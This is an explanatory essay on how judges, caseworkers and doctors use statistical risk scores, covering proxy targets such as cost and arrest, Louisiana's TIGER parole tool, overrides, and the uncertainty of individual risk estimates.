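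Others resist scores on principle. Esthappan cites research by Brayne and Christin in a southern American court, where judges saw risk scores as a way to monitor them and a threat to their professional skill, and in effect ignored the scores. Even a good score would have had no effect on decisions there, and an agency that introduced one might wrongly have blamed the score.

### Wrong scores in child protection

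Hiding a score from officials shows whether it changes their decisions, but an agency also needs to know what they do when the score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a score based on a family's records to help decide whether the county should investigate a report of suspected abuse or neglect. For a time, a software fault caused some of the displayed scores to be wrong, which made it possible to study how screeners responded.

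*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to screeners with the correct ones. Screeners had changed their decisions when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Altered COMPAS scores, by contrast, raised or lowered the ratings given by Vaccaro's online participants. The screeners had far more information, because they heard the allegation and could look into the family's history. If a family's score was too low but the caller described something alarming, a screener who took the call seriously would have departed from the score even without realising that the software was faulty. The errors were not randomly assigned, so cases with wrong scores may also have differed from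 the rest in other ways.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills describe a field experiment that randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm's predictions. When workers had the tool, the children in their cases later had fewer injuries that required hospital treatment, and racial disparities in the agency's interventions narrowed. Records of the workers' discussions suggest that the tool left them freer to concentrate on details it didn't cover, and the improvements do not seem to have come from copying its predictions.

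If that explanation is right, a score can improve decisions without making them follow the score more closely. An officer who sees that the 34% already reflects a man's unemployment and convictions could spend her time finding out whether he has really stopped seeing his old friends. The result also differs from those in Dane County and Virginia, where scores changed decisions but not outcomes. This may be because an investigation can uncover danger to a child, whereas bail had little effect on what people did after their release.

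### When overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how judges' overrides affected the accuracy of bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

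The more successful judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They also reacted less to dramatic events. Esthappan reports from the same research that judges were more likely to make harsher decisions than the scores supported after events such as the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime while on release, even though such an arrest is almost irrelevant to the next defendant's risk.

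An agency can identify useful overrides by comparing their outcomes with what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. Counting overrides isn't enough, because a judge with relevant information may override as often as one acting on a hunch. When a judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release, researchers have to estimate what that person would have done if released, using similar defendants whom other judges released.

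Esthappan's interviews show how hard it is to evaluate a single override on its own. A judge he calls Garcia refused to follow a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing about 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal record. In another case, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had a gun with a high-capacity magazine. Her county's tool didn't include weapons as a factor, so she may have used important information that was missing from the score. She may also have been reacting to the seriousness of the charge, which doesn't necessarily predict what he would do on release.

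### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Participants in a laboratory study usually get a short profile and a score. A judge also hears lawyers argue and can see the defendant, and in Dane County she has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Each extra piece of information can reduce the score's influence on the decision. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan that shows how large an effect can be when little other information is available. They gave 340 judges a written account of a drug case, varying whether the defendant was poor or well off and whether the account included a risk assessment.

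| Defendant | Chance of jail or prison without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Well off | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same assessment changed the chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points in each direction. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty made the poor defendant seem less blameworthy until the assessment turned the judges' attention to future crime. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, and they expected weaker effects in a real courtroom, where judges have richer evidence. Because the experiment used real judges, the main reason to doubt that its results apply to courts is probably that the decisions had no real consequences and the case lacked detail.

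Experience may make officials better or worse at using a score. An official who has handled thousands of cases can recognise an unusual one, but the outcomes she hears about are a biased sample. A judge learns when someone she released commits a crime, but she never learns that someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble, so her mistakes of the second kind go uncorrected.

Incentives also differ. People paid for accurate predictions in an experiment have one goal, whereas a judge may want to spare a teenager from prison even if she thinks he will reoffend. Part of the gap between laboratory and field results may also come from what researchers measure. Courts record yes-or-no decisions, and in the Carnegie Mellon experiment a score changed such decisions much less than it changed numerical estimates.

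### Workload

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American counties between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings there. He also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties. Court staff and lawyers told him that hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five minutes. One judge received the reports as the clerk called the case. In three of the counties, judges said that defendants often had no lawyer because there were too few public defenders, so the court lacked facts that a lawyer would have supplied.

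The same judge may examine some scores and defer to others. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reasons behind it to decide whether he agreed. But he found scores most useful when he was in a hurry, and then he went straight to the number because "I don't have time to go through all the file." Another judge paid attention only to very high or very low scores because she learned little from middling ones.

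Relying more on a score can be sensible when there is no time to read the file, as it was for the pathologists working against a countdown. But a judge who hasn't read the file can't use it to spot a wrong score, and the court's schedule is then as much at fault as the judge. These interviews show how judges explain their behaviour, not how much workload changes it. A court could measure that by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing how much the score changes decisions on busy and quiet days.

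### Blame

Judges also told Esthappan that they worried about the public's reaction if somebody they released went on to hurt someone. In one county, they described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. Needless detention rarely attracts such attention. A high score makes release riskier still for the judge because, as Albright argued about recommendations, a judge who goes against the tool takes the blame.

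Fear of blame can change a decision without changing the decision-maker's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge thinks a man has a 34% chance of committing a crime if she releases him, and considers such a crime 1.5 times as bad as detaining him needlessly. The expected loss is 0.34 × 1.5 = 0.51 from release and 0.66 from detention, so she releases him. Now suppose a report marks him "high risk", and she expects severe criticism if she releases him and he commits a crime. If this makes the crime three times as bad for her as needless detention, the expected loss from release rises to 0.34 × 3 = 1.02, which is more than 0.66, so she detains him. She still puts his risk at 34%, so the change doesn't come from anchoring or from new information about him.

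A low score can protect a judge who wants to be lenient. One judge admitted to Esthappan that he sometimes cited the risk score to justify releasing someone a victim wanted locked up. In Virginia, the sex-offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration rates and sentences for sex offenders fell overall after its introduction, because reductions for people with lower scores outweighed increases for those with higher ones. They suggest that low scores gave judges political cover. It is unclear how the tool could instead have shown judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, since it ranked offenders without estimating how likely anyone was to reoffend.

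Judges can face this kind of pressure from legislators as well as voters. Kentucky's trial judges have to win elections, whereas Virginia's legislature appoints its judges and decides after eight years whether to reappoint them (American Constitution Society, 2018). A Virginia judge may therefore worry about legislators as much as newspapers.

Judges who cite a score in public may not have relied on it. In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores when this helped them and otherwise set them aside, and that they faced no political consequences for being harsher than a score suggested.

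Fear of blame can't explain how Dane County's commissioners overrode their tool, because it should make officials depart from scores mostly in the harsher direction. Virginia's judges often did depart that way, since most of the people recommended for diversion didn't get it. Dane County's commissioners were more likely to override the tool toward leniency. When they could see its advice, they imposed cash bail in only 11% of the cases where it recommended a signature bond, but gave a signature bond in 48% of the cases where it recommended cash bail. They may have thought the county's framework too strict.

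## What does the score predict, and what does it leave out?

A reviewer may be right to override a score, because the score may predict the wrong event or omit something important. The probation officer wants to know whether the man will commit crimes, but the 34% is his chance of a new conviction within two years. A crime leads to a conviction only if somebody reports it, the police find the offender and a court finds him guilty. Some of the 66 in 100 people without a new conviction will therefore have committed crimes that nobody traced to them, and a few of the 34 with one may be innocent.

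The conviction is a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Builders can't avoid proxies, because a score can only be built to predict something that was recorded. If every crime had the same chance of leading to a conviction, the percentages would be too low, but the score would still tend to rank people correctly. A proxy does more harm when it is less accurate for some people than for others.

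### Health need and health cost

In the best-documented example, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Their paper is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The hospital they examined automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

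The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programme was partly intended to save money. The builders had also excluded race from the inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

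The two findings are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A patient who can't get time off work to see a specialist is still ill, but there is no specialist's bill. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same predicted cost.

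To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then trained three new models the same way but with different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

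| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%. The new model was worse at identifying expensive patients, but the patients it selected accounted for almost as much avoidable cost and considerably more illness. The 26.7% share is still far below the simulated 46.5%, at least partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no tool could have had in advance.

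The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Recorded conditions are also a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor will have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients get less care, the study probably understates the disparity.

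### Crime and arrest

Applying the same test to arrests means checking whether people who commit similar crimes are equally likely to enter the records. This is harder because nobody has a complete list of crimes and offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used the nearest substitute, about 3.5 million violent offences known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

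Police made an arrest in about 70% of murders but only about a quarter of rapes. Suppose 20 of 100 people released from prison each commit one more rape that the police hear about. Arrest records would show about five new offences, so a score built on them would severely understate the risk. The real gap would be larger, because many victims never go to the police.

Police also arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, the opposite of what critics usually expect. For robbery, they arrested 36% of white offenders and 19% of Black offenders. For aggravated assault, they arrested 62% and 44%. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar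 rates.

For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. An officer therefore can't correct a score by assuming that arrest records always exaggerate one group's offending. The direction of the error depends on the crime and the place, and a score that covers all arrests combines several such errors.

The score also mixes serious crimes with minor ones. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that the chance of any new arrest within two years, for a misdemeanour or felony, can over- or underestimate the chance of a violent crime. A judge concerned only with violence may be looking at a figure that mostly reflects thefts and drug offences.

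### Abuse and removal from home

The gap can be wider in child protection, where scores may be designed to predict the agency's own decisions. Whether an agency removes a child from home depends on both the danger to the child and how cautious the investigator is. Suppose children in two districts face the same danger, but investigators remove 10 in 100 in the first district and 5 in 100 in the second. A score that predicted removal and took account of the district would rate children in the first as twice as risky. It would also appear accurate when tested against later removals.

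Defector quotes a version of this argument from Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform. Supporters call a model successful if the cases it flags are more likely to end in foster care. But investigators who confuse a family's poverty with neglect may well make the same mistake a year later if the family is still poor.

New York City's child-protection agency chose a target closer to the harm it wants to prevent. According to Defector, whose critical account draws on an investigation by The Markup, the agency built its score from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The score's 279 variables include earlier investigations of the family, even those that found no abuse or neglect. That may be reasonable, since an unproven report may still predict harm. But an agency is more likely to discover harm in families it already watches, so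 an earlier investigation could raise a family's score partly because the agency has more complete records on that family.

### Records shaped by earlier decisions

Earlier decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A person in jail can't miss a court date or burgle a house, so a score's developers usually have to rely on data about people whom officials released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical entries in the data, but 40 of them made threats in court that nobody recorded. The judge detains those 40 and releases the other 60, of whom 6 commit a crime. The data will show a risk of 10%, because it includes outcomes only for the released defendants. If half of the detained defendants would have committed a crime, the risk for all 100 was 26%. The next defendant who makes threats will also get a score of 10%, and a judge who relied on it would release that defendant based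 on the outcomes of people who made no threats.

Louisiana's prison score, TIGER, may have this problem. Its developers at Louisiana State University (LSU) used 15 years of outcomes for more than 100,000 released prisoners. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that none of the second-degree murderers among them had returned to prison. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped develop the tool, concluded that a murderer would make a safer neighbour than a drug user or a drunk driver. But courts can impose life without parole for second-degree murder, and officials probably released the prisoners who seemed safest. This encouraging result is therefore much less informative about those still in prison than about people like those released.

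Low observed risk may also reflect help that people have already received. Suppose people with the man's three entries had weekly appointments with their officers, and 34 in 100 had a new conviction. Without those appointments, it might have been 45 in 100. If the officer decides that a 34% risk needs only monthly appointments, she is relying on a figure that weekly appointments helped to produce. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same problem because the care programme might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect before using patients' health to judge the tool.

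### Three reasons why a fact may be missing

A score with a good target can still leave out something important. The Dutch probation service's OxRec tool, for example, leaves out psychiatric illness. How a reviewer should handle an omission depends on the reason for it.

| Why the fact is missing | Example | What the reviewer should consider |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never receives it | The man has moved away from his old friends | It may be new information about his risk |
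| Builders had it but dropped it from the formula | A fact that added nothing once the formula included the others | Adjusting for it would probably count the same information twice |
| Builders excluded it for legal or moral reasons | Race | She should not bring it back, even if it predicts the target |

Builders sometimes leave out a fact because too few people in their data had it, but that fact may matter a great deal in the rare case where it applies. The officer therefore needs documentation that explains why a fact is missing. Leaving out a fact also doesn't remove its influence. The health tool's builders left out race, but the costs they predicted still reflected racial differences in access to care.

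### Good conduct in Louisiana's prisons

Under a 2024 Louisiana law, prisoners can ask the parole board for release only if TIGER rates them low risk. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Experts told the reporters that no other state used risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically.

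TIGER mostly uses facts from a prisoner's past, such as his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. It doesn't count what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Calvin Alexander, aged 70 and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote to say that his moderate rating made him ineligible. Decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

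Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but the board heard his case in 2021, before the law changed. His prison's warden praised his work on his addictions, and one board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Many people with a moderate risk never reoffend, so his record doesn't prove that his score was wrong. But the board can no longer hear evidence like the warden's about anyone with his rating.

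TIGER does not count conduct in prison. Including it might improve the tool's predictions a lot, or very little once criminal history is taken into account. The developers could find out by adding it to the formula. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes that some other tools do include behaviour in prison.

The omission would matter even if it didn't affect accuracy, because prisoners can do nothing to lower their scores and so have less reason to try. A prisoner with a moderate rating can't earn a hearing by behaving well. ProPublica explained in a later article that the law also requires three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one, so a prisoner with a low rating can still lose his hearing through bad conduct.

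Nordyke told ProPublica that TIGER was meant to direct counselling and training to the people most likely to reoffend. But the state had used it in parole decisions since 2018, and LSU had promoted it as a guide to who should be released. Before 2024, the board could consider the rating along with everything else.

The board released 185 prisoners in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, compared with 858 in the two years before. TIGER accounts for only part of this drop. The new law also requires unanimous votes, Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and many of the prisoners who were easiest to parole had already left under earlier reforms. More directly, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' scores.

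### Counting a fact twice

Most reviewers can adjust for what a score leaves out. As a practical rule, an omitted fact justifies changing the estimate only if it helps predict the target after accounting for the facts the score already includes.

It is easy to break this rule by accident. The officer sees the man's 34%, reads in his file that he misuses drugs, and decides that his risk must be higher. But drug misuse is already in the score and raised it from 23% to 34%. If she added its weight of 0.57 again, the total would rise from −0.66 to −0.09:

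1 / (1 + e^0.09) = 0.48

She would put his risk at 48%, but about 34 in 100 people with the same recorded facts, including drug misuse, had a new conviction.

The officer can also count a fact twice when it isn't in the formula. Suppose the file mentions debts. If people with debts are reconvicted more often mainly because many of them misuse drugs, the weight for drug misuse already covers most of the difference. But when a fact is in the formula, more detail about it in the file may still justify a different estimate. The tool records drug misuse only as yes or no, so it treats a man who occasionally smokes cannabis the same as one who injects heroin every day. If heroin users are reconvicted more often than other people with the same entry, the officer has a reason to go above 34% for them and below it for the cannabis smoker.

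The agency could use its records to find out whether the man's move away from his old friends should count. Suppose it looks up 200 earlier people with the same three entries and finds that 68 were reconvicted. Forty of the 200 had moved away from old friends, and 8 of those 40 were reconvicted, a rate of 20%. Among the other 160, 60 were reconvicted, or about 38%. The officer would then have good grounds for lowering her estimate of the man's risk to about 20%. She should also raise her estimate to about 38% for similar people who haven't moved, which is easy to forget.

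If 14 of the 40 had been reconvicted instead, their rate would be 35% and she would learn almost nothing new from the move. That could happen even if people who move away are reconvicted less often across the whole caseload, because they may also be more likely to have jobs. An officer working from experience tends to notice the overall pattern, since she can't easily compare only people with the same three entries.

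### When a predictive fact misleads

The rule has another limit, because a fact can improve the prediction of the target and still mislead the reviewer about her real concern. Suppose two men were each arrested three times last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first man's neighbourhood and for one in ten in the second man's. Three arrests would suggest about 6 offences for the first man and 30 for the second. Because chance affects arrest counts, a sensible estimate would move both figures towards an average of, say, 10, giving about 7 and 17. At those rates, the first man can expect 3.5 arrests next year and the second 1.7. The man from the heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested, although he commits fewer crimes.

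Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when builders should leave such a fact out. Let Y be the concern (crime), Y′ the proxy (arrest), Z the fact in question (neighbourhood) and X the facts already in the formula. If the predictions are linear in Z, including it makes them no better, and usually worse, at predicting crime whenever

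Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Among people who are alike on the other facts, those from heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests but commit less crime. Builders can calculate from their data how neighbourhood policing relates to arrests, but they usually have to assume how it relates to crime.

The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from one large American county. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under various assumptions. Adding the neighbourhood made predictions of crime worse when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and better when they assumed that these people offended more by a large enough margin. The simulation therefore can't show which formula a real county should use.

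The evidence from health care is firmer, because there the researchers had data on illness as well as cost. Using data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, they trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had.

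A fact such as the man's address might therefore predict a new conviction and still be a bad reason for the officer to raise her estimate of how likely he is to commit crimes. She would need to ask whether it reflects his behaviour or the attention he gets from the police.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for statistical prediction, also gave the classic example of when to ignore it. A formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the 90%, because a broken leg is easy to verify, makes the trip very unlikely, and is too rare for the formula's builders to have included.

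Few facts in a probation file are like this. The man may have exaggerated his break with his old friends, plenty of people on probation make similar changes, and some of them reoffend anyway. Calvin Alexander's case comes closer, because he is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, which was probably rare among the released prisoners in TIGER's data. His condition would make many crimes very difficult, but it would hinder selling drugs less, so the board would still need to consider which crimes it was worried about.

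Exceptions are worth making only if enough of them are genuine. Suppose a tool's yes-or-no predictions are right in 70% of ordinary cases but in only 10% of genuine exceptions. An officer who reverses the prediction raises her chance of being right from 10% to 90% in a genuine exception, but lowers it from 70% to 30% in an ordinary case. The gain is twice the loss, so she will do better than the tool only if more than a third of her exceptions are genuine.

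Many professionals seem to fall short of this standard. The bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied could see and hear the defendants, yet most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They evidently made exceptions for too many ordinary details, or for the wrong ones.

The doctors in the health-cost study had extra information too, including details from patients' medical records. The patients enrolled in the programme were 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Choosing the same number of patients at random from each level of the score would have captured 3.4% of those conditions, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have captured 6.4%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the racial bias, since 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% under random choice,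 but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgment, because administrative rules also affected who could enrol and doctors may have favoured patients they expected to benefit over those who were sickest. Still, it gives little sign that access to the full record led doctors to the patients whose illness the score had missed.

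## How certain is a percentage about one person?

An officer who knows what the man's score predicts and what it leaves out still can't tell whether he will be one of the 34 in 100 who have a new conviction. Researchers call this aleatory uncertainty. She also can't be sure that 34% is the right figure, because the builders estimated it from a limited number of people. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

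More data can reduce doubt about the percentage, but not about what will happen to the person. Knowing that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails doesn't let anyone predict the next toss.

### The interval around 34%

Suppose the 34% came directly from 100 earlier people with the same three entries, of whom 34 had a new conviction. Another 100 people of the same kind might easily have included 30 or 39. The usual way to express this doubt is a 95% confidence interval. It starts from the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling:

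√(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.047

The interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples, gives 25% to 44%. With 1,000 people and 340 new convictions, the interval would be 31% to 37%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for people with these entries.

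The interval's width matters most near a threshold. The interval based on 1,000 people lies entirely within the agency's medium band, which starts at 30%. If the figure is based on only 100 people, the true rate has roughly a one in five chance of being below 30%. The officer's best estimate would still be 34%, but she would have more reason to look for more information before relying on the label.

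Most developers of medical risk scores don't report this uncertainty, and Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that they should. One exception is CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with an interval of about 48% to 69%. Some forensic tools also give a range. *On Individual Risk* (2014) cites a typical result from the COVR program, which puts a person's likelihood of violence in the next several months between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%.

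When a score combines many facts, few people in the data may share one patient's exact combination, so the simple formula is not adequate. A common alternative is bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample from the original data, picking people at random and allowing repeats, then rebuilds the score from that sample. After thousands of rounds, the spread in the patient's results shows how much the estimate depends on who happened to be in the data.

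Riley and colleagues compared two scores for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one from 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other from a random 500 of those patients, of whom 35 died. The score built from 500 patients put one person's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, so wide that a doctor could hardly base a decision on it.

Allowing for uncertainty can even change the best estimate. In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gave 5.1%, but his bootstrap results averaged 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy. A difference this small changes the decision only for people whose risk is close to their threshold.

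### What the interval leaves out

A narrow interval doesn't show that a score is right. It accounts for chance variation in the sample, but it is reliable only if the man comes from the same population as the people in the data. If reconviction has become rarer since the data were collected, the true rate for people like him could be far below the interval of 31% to 37%, and only a test on newer cases would reveal this. The interval also doesn't account for a mistake in his file or for crimes that never led to a conviction. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) points out that builders often use the same data to choose which facts the score uses and to calculate the interval, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

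An interval may be narrow partly because of an assumption. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people (35%) committed further violence, and Wilson's formula gives an interval of 27% to 44%. Imrey and Dawid fitted a single logistic curve to all nine categories, which narrowed the interval to 27% to 35%. The curve uses data from the other categories, but it assumes that the log odds rise by the same amount at each step. The observed rate is at the top of the narrower interval, so anyone who doubts the assumption has some reason to prefer the wider one.

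An interval for a group's average also doesn't show how members of the group differ. Hanson and Howard give the example of a bin of coins from two machines, one whose coins land heads 60% of the time and one whose coins land heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the interval would run from about 49% to 51%, although no coin in the bin has a 50% chance of heads.

### The dispute over individual prediction

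Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued that a figure can be reliable for a group but of little use for judging any one member, just as a poll can predict an election but not one person's vote. They calculated the margin of error for an individual by putting a sample size of 1 into Wilson's formula. The resulting interval for VRAG's fifth category was 3% to 91%, and the formula gives the same interval for the man's 34%. They concluded that such margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and that professionals should be extremely cautious with these tools or perhaps stop using them.

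In a later reply to this argument, the psychiatrist Mossman wrote that many forensic mental health professionals had come to believe that wide intervals made the tools virtually useless for assessing individuals.

One of Hart, Michie and Cooke's own examples shows what is wrong with the calculation. If a dealer draws one card from a full deck, the chance that it isn't a diamond is exactly 75%. Their method gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single draw, even though the only uncertainty is about which card will come up.

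Imrey and Dawid explain why the formula fails. A sample of one person can contain one reoffender or none, but never 0.34 of one. The formula also relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for tiny samples. Above all, changing the sample size in a formula for a group's rate doesn't turn it into a formula for one member's risk. Cooke and Michie later used a different formula, designed for measurements such as weight. A man predicted to weigh 80 kg might weigh 60 or 100, but he either has a new conviction or doesn't, so there is no comparable spread of outcomes to calculate.

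Hanson and Howard (2010) objected that an interval meant to contain the outcome of a yes-or-no event will run from 0 to 1 whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%, however good the tool is. A test that reliably separated offenders with a 94% risk from those with a 6% risk would transform criminal justice, yet both groups would get the same useless interval. The same problem arises when a clinician rates people "low" or "high" without a number, unless those words mean below 5% and above 95%. Scurich and John (2012) took a Bayesian view, in which a probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports a belief and so can apply to a single case.

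These replies refute the 3% to 91% range, but part of the original argument still holds. Nobody can work out the man's own risk, if he has one, from this kind of data. Everyone with his three entries might have a 34% chance of a new conviction, or 34 in 100 might be certain to have one and the other 66 certain not to. Researchers who record one outcome per person would see the same pattern in both cases. Imrey and Dawid call such estimates "individualized" rather than individual because each is the average for a group chosen to resemble the person.

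Records that follow the same people over time can reveal more about how much individuals differ. In *Closer than they appear*, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021) used such records from Kentucky's courts to study defendants' chances of missing a court date. They found that most defendants' chances were effectively indistinguishable. This supports some of Hart, Michie and Cooke's scepticism with much better statistics. The same method could have led to the opposite conclusion if the facts about defendants had predicted missed court dates much more strongly.

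A score can still be useful without revealing anyone's own risk. If people scored at 34% are reconvicted more often than people scored at 10%, and supervision works, concentrating it on the first group can prevent more crime, even though nobody will know which of them it stopped from reoffending.

The critics were also right that small samples produce unreliable scores. Hart and Cooke (2013) got wide intervals from a study of 90 sex offenders, of whom 16 reoffended. But those intervals were for groups of people with the same score, and data on more offenders would have narrowed them.

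### Which group does the man belong to?

The man belongs to many groups with different reconviction rates, and the data don't show which group should determine his risk. This is called the reference-class problem. For example, the 200 earlier people share his three entries, but his file might also record that he lives in a hostel.

| Group | New convictions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
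| Everyone the office supervised | 163 of 740 | 22% | 19% to 25% |
| People with his three entries | 68 of 200 | 34% | 28% to 41% |
| Three entries, moved away from old friends | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Three entries, living in a hostel | 27 of 60 | 45% | 33% to 58% |
| Three entries, moved away and living in a hostel | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |

Each rate is correct for its group. The broadest group gives a precise rate, but most of its members have little in common with him. Narrower groups resemble him more, but they contain fewer people, and some of their rates are above 34% while others are below. Only five people share all the listed facts, which is too few to show whether his risk is above or below 34%. A group containing only him would have no past outcomes from which to calculate a rate.

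A person's risk can depend as much on where they live or get treatment as on what is in their file. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found that rates of later violence among people whom structured tools rated high risk varied widely between studies, even with the same tool. The rates were higher where violence was more common in the population. In English primary care, *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* found that patients' estimated heart-disease risks changed substantially when the calculation allowed for differences between doctors' practices.

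### Equally accurate scores that disagree

People who build risk scores have the same problem when they decide which facts to include. Suppose two teams start with the three entries. One team adds the person's move away from old friends, and the other adds that the person lives in a hostel.

| Score | People with the added fact | People without it | The man's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three entries plus the move | 20% | 38% | 20% |
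| Three entries plus the hostel | 45% | 29% | 45% |

Across the 200 people, both scores have an average squared difference from the outcome of about 0.22. Both also match the observed rates, so the agency has no statistical reason to prefer either, but the man's risk is more than twice as high on one as on the other. A third team could include both facts in its score. If their effects on the log odds are additive, his risk would be about 28%, but five people are too few to test that assumption.

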